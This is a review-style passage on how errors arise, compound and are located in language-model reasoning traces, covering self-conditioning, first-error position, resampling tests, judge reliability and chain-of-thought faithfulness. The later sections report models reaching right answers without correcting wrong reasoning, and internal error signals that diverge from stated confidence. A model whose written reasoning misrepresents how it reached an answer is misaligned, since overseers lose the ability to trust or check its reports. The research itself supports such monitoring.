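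Dziri and colleagues found that the share of fully correct results fell towards zero in the deeper layers of the graph, and that propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. They concluded that the models could perform single steps but failed to plan and combine them. A constant rate of slips would produce the same pattern, though. If a model slips on 1% of steps and never corrects itself, 63% of chains contain a mistake by step 100, but only 1% make a new one at that step, so most errors late in a chain will be inherited even if the plan is perfect.

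They also proved that under certain assumptions, the chance of a wrong answer grows exponentially towards a limit that is close to certainty. The crucial assumption is that a model which has gone wrong recovers only by luck. If ε is the chance of a slip at each step and c is the greatest chance of recovery, the probability sₙ of being right after n steps satisfies

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) sₙ₋₁ + c,

and the bound levels off at c/(c + ε). With a slip rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, that is 9%. With a recovery rate of 10%, it is 91%, however long the chain. Reasoning models often check and revise their work, so a low recovery rate is a poor assumption for them, and the proof does not show that they must fail on long problems.

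Inherited errors can persist without any new mistakes. Serval (2026, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*) gave Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, a 400-step record-keeping task that included adding one to a running count at each step. In 20 unaltered runs, the model never miscounted. In another experiment, Serval made one count ten too high. The model kept the extra ten in all 20 runs, evidently continuing from the altered number. When each later message included a reminder of the correct count, the model recovered in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

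The same task shows that a slip rate can rise without earlier slips causing the rise. The model also had to notice when a record's code had appeared before. Its chance of a first mistake on this part rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to about 1.1% in the second. But in the second half it was no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps back. The additional errors came from codes it had seen 150 or more steps earlier, which could appear only later in the run, and from new codes that it wrongly reported as repeats. The later steps were harder, so the rise is not good evidence that earlier slips caused later ones or that the model lost its strategy.

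### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Testing for dependent slips requires changing the earlier steps and watching for new errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as accurate if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so the measure excludes inherited errors.

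Models with 4 to 32 billion parameters first answered without intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, reaching that failure rate would have taken 69 turns. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them, so neither operation was the main problem.

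Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the fraction that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, which suggests that length alone lowers accuracy. Their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers grew. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but they also did worse with more errors.

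This is direct evidence of dependent slips, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of errors with more errors. The artificial histories are an extreme case, because their errors may be evidence that the task is no longer ordinary addition. Removing old turns from the history reduced the effect, as expected if the errors were causing it.

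Whether reasoning removed the effect of earlier wrong answers depended on how the model had learned to reason. Gemma 3 models prompted to write a chain of thought still showed the effect. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their traces did not refer back to those answers, so the models may have recomputed the total from the original words.

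Reasoning models could also complete far more additions in one turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If slips were independent and the models never corrected them, those lengths would imply about one slip in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini.

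The thinking-mode experiment does not rule out dependent slips in reasoning models, because the models saw their earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them, and they started a new chain of thought at each turn. Within a single chain, a model continues from the text that contains its mistake. R1's graph searches show that such a mistake can send everything after it in the wrong direction. Researchers could test whether it also makes new mistakes more likely by planting an error partway through a reasoning model's chain of thought and comparing the later steps with those that follow a correct version of the same length.

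## Where the first error appears and how it spreads

Because R1 overlooked one arrow, it made a long, orderly search through the wrong part of a graph. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern in mathematics in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, arguing that most failures begin at a few early points, after which the reasoning stays coherent but leads to a wrong answer. Their data are fairly good evidence that many wrong answers involve only one or two bad steps. The evidence that those steps come early is weaker, because traces tend to get longer once they have gone wrong.

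### Early errors in competition mathematics

The traces came from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. It worked on problems from the AMC and AIME, two American competitions for school students. Zhu and colleagues split each trace into segments at every blank line. Google's Gemini 3 Pro labelled each segment valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. A *failure onset* is an invalid segment that comes directly after a valid one, so a trace can have several.

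Over 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace, and 43.5% of the incorrect traces were localised failures, with exactly one invalid segment. Zhu and colleagues describe the segments after an onset as plausible and consistent with the initial mistake, but they don't count how many were. The labels are indirect evidence of this, since a trace whose only invalid segment is near the start has only valid segments after it.

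Error positions are given as fractions of the whole trace, which makes errors look earlier than they are. Incorrect traces were much longer than correct ones, mostly because the model kept going after the first error. If a model goes wrong at segment 20 and stops at segment 40, the error is halfway through. If it continues to segment 100, the same error is a fifth of the way through.

The three failures the paper prints in detail, from models of different sizes, also fit the description poorly, because the early work was sound in each and the trouble came later. In one, the model correctly calculated that an atom would emit a wave 4.49 cm long, decided this was impossible, and searched for a mistake in its units without settling on an answer. In another, it set up the right equations for a geometry problem but abandoned them because the numbers were large. In the third, it gave the right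 answer but could not prove it.

Zhu and colleagues also looked for signs of uncertainty at the turning point by measuring the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is higher when several tokens are about equally likely. Average entropy rose sharply in the segment where a failure began, compared with the segments around it. However, they don't report how often entropy also rises in valid segments, so it is unclear how well a spike predicts an error.

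To see whether the failures were avoidable, the researchers had the model continue several times from the last valid segment. In more than 20% of failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. That figure depends on the number of attempts, which the paper does not give. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 23% of the time.

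The repair method GUARD checks for an unusually uncertain token at the start of a paragraph. When it finds one, it tries three short continuations, two of which begin with "Wait," and "Let me reconsider:", and keeps the one with the lowest entropy. A separate rule ends the reasoning if the model hesitates when its token budget is nearly used up. GUARD raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%, but only to 53.0% without the stopping rule. Trying other continuations at uncertain places therefore added less than two percentage points by itself. This is weak support for the idea that these places decide the outcome.

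### Cutting the trace before and after a step

A wrong step in a failed trace is not necessarily the reason for the failure. To test whether it is, an experimenter can cut the trace just before the step, have the model write many new continuations, and count how many reach the right answer. The experimenter then does the same with the step left in. Suppose a trace has six steps and a wrong answer, and step 4 is the suspect. These made-up results would be strong evidence against it:

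| Text the model keeps | Correct continuations out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–2 | 13 |
| Steps 1–3 | 12 |
| Steps 1–4 | 2 |
| Steps 1–5 | 2 |

Keeping step 4 lowers the success rate from 60% to 10%. With 20 continuations in each condition, the margin of error on that 50-point drop is about 25 points either way, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. If only two of the 20 continuations without step 4 had succeeded, either an earlier step would be the cause or the problem would be too hard for the model. If 11 of the 20 with step 4 had succeeded, the model could usually recover from it, and the step alone would not explain the wrong answer.

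The 50-point drop may understate the harm, because some of the new continuations will repeat the original mistake. Suppose 5 of the 20 continuations from step 3 repeated the wrong step and failed. Then 12 of the other 15, or 80%, succeeded. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses this stricter comparison to measure a sentence's importance, comparing the answers the model gives after the original sentence with those it gives after a replacement that differs in meaning.

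Even this can miss part of the effect, because reasoning models often return to an idea after an experimenter has removed it. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out this problem and addresses it by intervening repeatedly until the idea stays out of the trace, then counting the interventions.

Zhu and colleagues sampled new continuations only from before the onset. Without a matching set from after it, they can't show that the chance of success fell at that point. This gap is easy to overlook because they define an invalid segment as one that "introduces an error that prevents reaching the correct final answer", which makes it harmful by definition. The definition also excludes mistakes that the model repaired or that made no difference, so failures look more localised than they would under a purely logical standard.

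The paper also describes a valid segment as one that is logically valid given the problem and the earlier segments, and the two definitions can give different results. With GUARD, the small model finished the calculation in the geometry problem it had abandoned. It worked out 4 × 1521 × 1269 as 7,718,596, which is 2,000 too low. The next number was therefore 10,892,000, but the model took its square root as if it were 10,890,000, the correct value, so the two mistakes cancelled out. By the logical standard this trace has two invalid steps, but neither prevented the correct answer.

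### How much carries over to logic

The cutting test needs only a problem with a checkable answer, so it also works for logic. Its results need more careful interpretation when a question has few possible answers. On true-or-false questions, a model whose reasoning has gone wrong will still be right about half the time by chance, so even a fatal step may lower the success rate only from 100% to 50%.

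A single bad step followed by valid ones is also easy to find in logic. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* includes a trace in which a model simplifying a Boolean expression drops a pair of brackets in step 2, then evaluates the altered expression correctly. Brackets can reverse the result. For example, "not (False or True)" is false, but "(not False) or True" is true.

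The tendency for errors to appear early is less likely to carry over from competition mathematics to relational problems. In competition mathematics, a solver chooses an approach near the start, and a bad choice can spoil everything after it. In a chain of kinship facts, each hop is much like the last, so there is no obvious reason for errors to concentrate in the first few.

Outside mathematics, *AbductionBench* (2026) tests reasoning from evidence to the best explanation. Across eight models, unresolved contradictions were more common in incorrect traces than in correct ones, starting in the first steps, before the model had settled on any explanation. These early contradictions may cause the failures, but harder problems could also produce both.

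*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that early errors carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases, middle errors in 27.4%, and late errors in 22.5%. In the remaining cases, the model corrected the error or got around it. The type of task mattered more than the error's position. Among late errors with three or four steps still to go, 38.1% carried through on BIG-Bench Hard, which includes logic puzzles, compared with 4.8% on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

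### Where an error starts and where it shows

An error may become visible well after the step that caused it, as in the problem about whether Alex is hot and in GPT-5's failed proof of "A and C". In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish an error's *origin* from its *exposure*, and they built a method called PRO to find the origin.

PRO uses a language model to check whether each step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted, and whether it is a valid basis for the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits that part of the trace into smaller steps and checks again. The first step that still fails is the exposure. The language model then proposes up to five possible origins and rewrites each in turn. PRO tests whether each rewrite fits the surrounding steps and uses the results to choose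 the most likely origin. This is weaker causal evidence than cutting the trace, because PRO doesn't check whether the repair leads to a correct answer.

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV, which checks steps only in the forward direction. On 400 solutions to GSM8K problems, PRO located up to 6 percentage points more of the first errors with three of the four language models, but it had no advantage with the fourth. The gains, shown in the table, were larger on 450 traces of medical reasoning, half of which contained a planted error.

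| Model doing the checking | Errors located, GoV | Errors located, PRO | Correct traces passed, GoV | Correct traces passed, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% | 40.0% | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9% | 38.2% | 80.4% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% | 42.2% | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4% | 27.1% | 88.4% | 86.7% |

PRO found more of the errors but also raised more false alarms. Because half the traces were correct, these nearly cancelled out for three of the four models, and the overall share of correct verdicts changed by less than one point, while only Llama clearly improved.

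The best evidence for the distinction comes from an artificial arithmetic task whose depth the researchers could vary. With Llama, GoV's score fell from 99% at depth 2 to 47% at depth 8, and PRO's fell from 98% to 57%. One would expect these drops if errors in deeper problems were exposed farther from where they originated, but Wang and colleagues did not measure that distance.

Their main example, about a boy with diabetes, is less convincing. Step 2 makes an unsupported claim about the cause, steps 3 and 4 are plausible, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug that makes people urinate more. GoV flagged step 5, while PRO correctly identified step 2, which contained the planted error. But a premature claim about the cause of diabetes is unlikely to make a model confuse insulin with furosemide, so step 5 looks more like a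 second mistake than a consequence of the first.

A checker can also report a spreading error when there is none. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that flags a faulty step and then the steps that depend on it. In one trace it flagged 18 steps in a row, all of which depended on the statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. That statement is true (for example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 − 6), but the tool had looked up a similar but different claim and treated it as a refutation. About 44% of the tool's false alarms arose because it had flagged an earlier step.

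### Models locating their own errors

If models could find the first error in their own traces, they could retry from there. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models of 3 to 120 billion parameters could find it, using questions about mathematics, science and common sense. The models wrote one step per paragraph. When an answer was wrong, the researchers told the model so and asked for the number of the first faulty step. For comparison, they joined the same steps into continuous text and asked the model to quote the words where the error began.

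The reference answers came from three Claude models, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with other models. All three chose the same step in 68% of cases. A model's choice gives a *clean prefix* if it falls at or before the reference error, so that the text before the chosen step contains no mistake.

| Result | Numbered steps | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prefix, out of all attempts | 65.5% | 47.5% |
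| Unusable reply | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Clean prefix, out of usable replies | about 66% | about 65% |

The last row, calculated from the first two, suggests that numbered steps helped mainly because a step number is easier to give than an exact quotation. Numbered steps may also have helped the larger models find the error. On traces where a model gave a usable reply in both formats, models with at least 14 billion parameters chose a step after the reference error 25% of the time with numbered steps and 30% with continuous text. For the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 8% and 15%. The smaller models showed no clear benefit.

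Telling a model that its answer is wrong makes the task much easier. When the models had to judge their own answers, they flagged only 55% of the wrong ones and accepted 89% of the right ones.

On a problem about the distance between two parallel lines, Qwen2.5-32B used a mistaken method in step 3 and got a wrong answer. When told that the answer was wrong, it incorrectly identified step 4 as the source of the error. It restarted from there, with the mistaken method still in place, and got another wrong answer. It then identified step 3 as the error, chose a different method, and correctly found that the distance was 7.

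Averaged over the models, new attempts from a clean prefix succeeded 2.7 times as often as attempts from a prefix that still contained the error. However, the two kinds of prefix came from different traces, and a model probably finds its errors more easily on easier problems, where a new attempt is also more likely to succeed. A clean prefix also tends to be shorter, which gives the model more freedom to change course. Cutting each trace both before and after the reference error would remove the difference in difficulty, but not the difference in length.

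Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, found a smaller difference in programming tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model made four new attempts from each prefix. At least one attempt succeeded for 28.7% of the clean prefixes and 16.3% of the others. About half of the model's choices came after the reference error.

They also used these restarts in training, which gives somewhat better evidence that the location matters. Restarting from the step that the model identified as the source of the error reached the same pass rate two to three times as fast as ordinary reinforcement learning, while restarting from a random step was no faster. However, the identified steps tended to be earlier than the random ones, which may explain part of the advantage.

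### A trace as a tree

These methods all search for a step that is wrong in itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARBOR* that whether a step is a mistake often depends on what the model has already established and which options are still open, so their method, also called ARBOR, represents a whole trace as a tree.

First, a language model classifies each step by what it does, such as deriving a result, making an assumption, checking something, or rejecting a possibility. It also rewrites the content in a standard form, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" count as the same fact. An ordinary program then builds a tree in which each point is a result linked to the one it came from, and each assumption opens a new branch. The program is given the rules and the solution, so it can check whether a step follows from what earlier steps have established and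 whether a branch can still lead to a correct answer.

ZebraLogic is a set of puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house. In one of these puzzles, Qwen3-8B splits the problem into two cases at step 66.

| Step | Taken alone | In the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 86: leaves Case 2 | A change of approach | Premature, because Case 2 could still succeed |
| 87–88: derive a result | A deduction | Repetition of step 68 in new words |
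| 90: derives a result | A deduction | Contradicts the assumption behind Case 1 |
| 113: leaves Case 1 | A change of approach | Justified, because step 112 has ruled out Case 1 |

A process reward model, trained to score individual steps, missed the error in step 90 and flagged the correct retraction in step 112. Across the study, four experts reviewed the steps that each method had flagged. They confirmed 78% of the deductions that ARBOR flagged as unsupported, but only 9% of those flagged by the process reward model. ARBOR was much less reliable at spotting branches that the language model had abandoned too soon. The experts confirmed 32% of the branches it flagged, compared with 27% for a method that only looked for words such as "alternatively".

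Part of the difficulty is that ARBOR judges these decisions with hindsight. A branch counts as viable if it can lead to the known solution, but the model doesn't know the solution. Leaving a branch to try another may be a sensible way to search, even if the first branch was viable.

When models abandoned a good branch, the main effect was wasted effort. Typically, about 21% of a trace's tokens came between leaving such a branch and returning to it, but traces with this fault were hardly more likely to end in a wrong answer than others of the same length. Traces with a deduction that the established results did not permit had about 2.9 times the odds of a wrong answer. Submitting an answer that the model's results or the puzzle contradicted had the strongest association, with ten times the odds, but such an answer is wrong almost by definition. So even with a method designed to look at whole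 traces, bad individual steps explain wrong answers better than a badly organised search does.

However, depending on the task, a sixth to a third of failed traces had reached a complete correct solution at some point. The model then kept searching or checking, and most of these traces ended with a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. Finding the first error would not explain why the model gave up a correct solution.

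ARBOR works only when a program can determine what follows and what can still succeed. That suits logic puzzles but excludes most open-ended reasoning. The results above come from a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the part that classifies steps would need adjusting for models outside the Qwen3 family.

### Local coherence after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it could improve individual steps without making the whole argument sound. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* that this happens. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, and had GPT-4o translate its solutions into first-order logic and look for false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic mistakes and formatting errors. A solution is *coherent* if GPT-4o finds none of these errors.

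The researchers counted a trace as coherent only if its answer was right, so the experiment can't show that training made wrong solutions more coherent. On problems that the model could solve only after training, about 85% of the new traces were coherent, while the old ones all counted as incoherent because their answers were wrong. The problems that the model solved both before and after training allow a fairer comparison, and on those coherence also improved, to as much as 96%.

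Even that result is uncertain, because GPT-4o correctly identified the type of error in only 57.8% of the human-labelled solutions. Chu and colleagues provide better evidence that individual steps can improve without the whole argument improving. Their fine-tuned models more often gave a wrong answer after a trace in which every step was correct.

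## What the diagnosis of traces adds to a capability evaluation

An evaluator who knows only a model's accuracy can't predict whether the model would gain more from a step checker, a wider search or several attempts at each problem. Traces can help with this, and four measurements are worth reporting beside accuracy:

- *Fully valid traces*: the share of traces in which every step is valid.
- *First-error position*: the number of the earliest wrong step.
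- *Local or structural failure*: the share of wrong answers whose traces contain an invalid step, and the share whose traces contain none.
- *Recovery*: how often the model still reaches the right answer after an error, and whether it corrects the error in writing.

The share of fully valid traces can be far lower than the share of valid steps. In the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected, Claude Sonnet 4 got over half of its steps right but wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Answer accuracy is not a reliable measure of valid traces either, since MATP found that some general models matched reasoning models on answers but more often lacked a complete argument.

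Recovery involves both noticing an error and repairing it. *ExComm* (2026), a method for AI agents, records the step at which each error occurs and the step, if any, at which the agent corrects it. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open models solved fewer than 40% of problems even when they had the location of the error, so an evaluator should score noticing and repairing separately.

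### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two hypothetical models each solve 60 of 100 ten-step problems. Model A always works toward what the question asks, but it has a 5% chance of making an invalid inference at each step and never recovers from one, so it solves about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the problems. Model B makes only valid inferences, but it misreads the same 40 questions every time and works out something they didn't ask for.

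| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 60% |
| Fully valid traces | 60% | 100% |
| Average first-error position | about step 5 | no errors |
| Wrong answers with an invalid step | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| *Predicted:* accuracy on 20-step problems | 36% | 60% |
| *Predicted:* accuracy if a checker finds every invalid step and the model redoes it | about 100% | 60% |
| *Predicted:* accuracy if the model pursues several targets and keeps the result that fits the question | 60% | up to 100% |
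| *Predicted:* at least one right answer in five attempts | 99% | 60% |

Searching over targets does not help Model A because its wrong answers are already the right kind of answer. If the question is how Ann is related to Dan, "aunt" and "great-grandmother" both name a family relationship.

How we expect Model B to do on longer problems depends on where it makes its errors. It misreads a question once, at the start, so length makes no difference. The model in the PrOntoQA experiments instead took misleading steps during its reasoning, and longer problems give it more chances to do so. If Model B had a 5% chance of taking a misleading step at each point, its accuracy would fall as fast as Model A's.

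How much repeated sampling helps depends on whether the same failure recurs, which a single trace can't show. If Model B misread a random 40% of questions on each attempt, it would also have a 99% chance of at least one right answer in five. But if Model A's slips came from a kinship rule that it always got wrong, five attempts would barely help. An evaluator therefore has to run each problem several times to see which failures recur.

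Someone also has to pick out the right attempt. Model A gives the right answer in at least three of five attempts 68% of the time. If its wrong answers are all different, the right answer is the most common one 91% of the time. Step scores can help with the choice. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, found that filtering attempts by predicted success and then using step scores consistently improved the selection.

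### First errors in olympiad physics

*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these measurements for 18 models on 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems. Three judges (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro) divide each response into key steps and grade each step 1, 0.5 or 0. The first error is the earliest step with a grade below 1.

| Model | Right answers | Average step score, out of 100 | Average first-error position |
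|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.2 | 33.7% | 47.6 | similar to Claude's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 49.6 | 2.48 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 20.0% | 32.7 | 1.62 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 25.0 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.7% | 3.7 | step 1 in 96.8% of cases |

Grok and Claude first go wrong at a similar depth, but Grok completes 21.8% of the problems without an error, roughly 30% more than Claude, which implies about 17% for Claude. The average position of the first error can be the same despite such a difference. If the average covers only derivations that contain an error, it does not measure how many there were. If it also covers error-free derivations, very different models can have the same average. For example, on five-step problems, a model that fails half the time at step 2 and half at step 3 has an average of 2.5 and completes no problems. If a finished problem counts as "step 6", a model that fails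 at step 1 on 70% of problems and finishes the other 30% also has an average of 2.5.

Grok also had more right answers (33.7%) than error-free derivations (21.8%), so more than a third of its right answers came with at least one step below full marks. Some of those steps were probably harmless. In one case, GPT-5.2 gave a correct entropy calculation half marks because the response hadn't explained the method, while a human expert gave it full marks.

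First-error position has an advantage over the average step score because it doesn't depend on how judges score the steps after the error. In one printed example, Claude misread the spacing of peaks in a graph and put the wrong value into a correct formula. In another, Qwen2.5-VL-72B got a coefficient wrong and then correctly integrated the wrong expression. Both later steps are valid given what came before, but the judge, GPT-5.2, gave Claude's step 0.5 and Qwen's 0.

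Xu and colleagues also sorted 100 of Claude's wrong answers by cause. Misreading the situation, choosing the wrong physical law and misjudging the geometry together made up 64%. Algebra accounted for 18%, arithmetic for 6%, and incomplete derivations, the only clearly structural category, for 13%.

This breakdown gives a prediction we can check. Claude got about 72% of the problems wrong, and algebra or arithmetic caused about 24% of its errors, so a tool that did both perfectly might raise accuracy by 17 percentage points. In a separate experiment on 400 problems, access to a Python interpreter raised accuracy by 15.0 points. The close match is partly luck, since those 400 problems included more numerical ones and the breakdown rests on only 100 errors. Still, predicting the effect of a remedy and then trying it is a good way to test a breakdown of errors.

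### Does the trace reflect how the model got its answer?

All these measurements describe text, so they are evidence about how a model solves problems only if the text is faithful to the computation behind the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as unfaithful when some of the information that determines the answer goes directly from the question to the answer instead of passing through the written reasoning.

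Researchers test faithfulness by altering or removing the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four common methods: asking for an answer without reasoning, inserting an error, paraphrasing the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If a model still gets the right answer after an error is inserted, it may not have used the written reasoning, or it may have detected the error and corrected it.

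Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated these cases in three models that are now long out of date. They took correct solutions to school maths problems, changed one number, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Annotators counted a recovery from the error as faithful if the model pointed out the error, redid the calculation or at least wrote the correct number straight afterwards, and as unfaithful if the right answer appeared without a coherent correction. The table gives the results on GSM8K.

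| Model | Change to the number | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 3% | 65% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 3% | 29% | 68% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 7% | 72% | 21% |

GPT-4 usually corrected itself openly, but Claude 3 Opus almost never did, so a wrong number in Claude's trace did not reliably predict a wrong answer. GPT-4 was also more likely to recover when the question or an earlier line still contained the correct number. Across four collections of problems, it recovered in 95% to 99% of those cases, but in only 26% to 54% of cases where the error was in a new calculation and appeared twice.

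Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on four open reasoning models in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They put an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of the model's reasoning and let it continue. On GSM8K, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They recovered within the reasoning in under 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered within its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and only in the final answer in 20.1%.

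When no mistake was inserted, wrong reasoning led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of runs, partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. Among the GSM8K runs with wrong reasoning, 5% to 11% still had the right answer. Inserted mistakes therefore probably exaggerate the problem, since they fall on questions that the model can often solve, while a natural mistake may mean that it can't. Correct reasoning was followed by a wrong answer in at most 0.7% of runs, compared with about 2.7% in Chu and colleagues' short traces.

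Reasoning models can also correct themselves openly on logic problems. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tampered with correct traces from nine open models, for instance by adding a false fact or a wrong inference, and sampled eight continuations. Their 326 logic problems included judging formal arguments and ordering seven objects. Most models recovered on nearly all the problems. Across the experiments, expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more common just after the change and returned to normal within about five sentences.

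This was an easy test, because all the models had already solved every problem in it. Some of the inserted errors may also not have been errors. In the paper's example of a wrong inference, which comes from a problem about putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number, the inserted sentence only restates the problem correctly.

Another experiment, in mathematics, suggests that recovery depends mainly on the model that continues the trace. When QwQ-32B continued traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered on 97% of problems. When the smaller model continued traces from QwQ-32B, it recovered on 67%, only slightly more than the 65% it reached on its own traces.

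### Which steps change the outcome?

Even a faithful trace may not show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) resampled every step of Qwen3 models' solutions to maths problems, generating 50 continuations from each point. They call a step consequential if it changes the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer by more than ten percentage points. In one trace, two similar sentences had very different effects. The first raised a possible error in the problem setup and changed nothing. The second raised the possibility that the model had misplaced point A, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

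When the smallest model answered without its long reasoning mode, only about 2% of its steps were consequential. Judges that read the text were poor at finding these steps, and the best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise would allow. Trained judges did much better on wrong answers but were still weak on right ones.

Du and colleagues also tracked how the chance of the eventual wrong answer rose over a trace. With long reasoning on, it rose gradually in 59% of wrong answers, while in 24% a single step accounted for at least half the rise. With long reasoning off, sudden rises were somewhat more common than gradual ones. The long-reasoning results are evidence against blaming one step for most of a reasoning model's failures. A single logical error could still be the cause, since the chance of recovering from it may shrink gradually as the model builds on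 it. These results also come from one small model and exclude its longest traces.

A model's internal activity may contain information about errors that never appears in its written reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activity to predict whether a trace was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect trace, it scored the correct one higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that used surface features of the text. Yet the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 on wrong traces and 4.87 on correct ones. The internal classifier already reached 79% at the first step, probably before many of the errors had occurred, so it may partly detect how hard a problem is. A reader who checks the logic could also do much better than 59%, since the text classifier used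 only surface features.

Faithfulness thus varies with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models when the prompt hinted at an answer. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a trace from a family-tree puzzle is faithful.

### Judging the argument as an argument

An argument is valid or invalid whatever produced it, just as a proof can be checked without knowing how the mathematician thought of it. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) takes this approach by testing whether a trace's steps contradict one another, without assuming that they mirror the model's computation. This approach supports only some of the claims that evaluators make.

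| Claim | Does the reply rescue it? |
|---|---|
| The model wrote a fully valid proof for 70% of the problems. | Yes, because this is a claim about the text. |
| In 20% of wrong answers, every written step was valid. | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Readers can check the model's answers by following its proofs. | Yes, if the proofs are complete and the answers match them. |
| The model cannot make a certain inference. | No. It may make the inference without writing it down, or fail at it only in long arguments. |
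| Step 4 caused the wrong answer. | No. This needs a resampling test. |
| A step checker would raise accuracy by ten points. | No, but a trial with a checker would settle it. |

A valid proof is stronger evidence about a model's ability than an invalid one. If a model writes a valid proof that it could not have copied, it can produce such proofs at least sometimes. An invalid proof shows that the model failed on that occasion, and several weaknesses could explain the failure.

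### Hidden traces and unreliable judges

Evaluators can't see the full traces of many leading models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer interfaces return only a short summary of the reasoning. A summary can leave out a wrong step or its correction, so the first error in the summary may not be the model's first error. Evaluators can ask for a full derivation in the answer, as Xu and colleagues did, but a reasoning model writes that derivation after its hidden reasoning and may omit the false starts. Evaluators can grade the derivation as an argument, but it is weak evidence of how often the model recovers from errors.

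The judges are another weak point. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 of them on 1,860 steps that experts had graded. GPT-5 was the best at finding the first error, scoring 71% when flawed and flawless solutions count equally. One specialised judge scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an older benchmark with mostly easier problems, but only 37.3 on theirs. Weak judges accepted almost every step. Judging by its published scores, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. These are 2025 models, and newer judges are probably better.

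Logic may be somewhat easier to judge. On an older set of traces about ordering objects, von Recum and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 located 82.7% of first errors and GPT-4 40.7%. A judge should also beat guesses based only on step position. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), such guesses found at most 19% of the first errors in flawed GSM8K solutions, while two fairly small judges found 49% and 52%.

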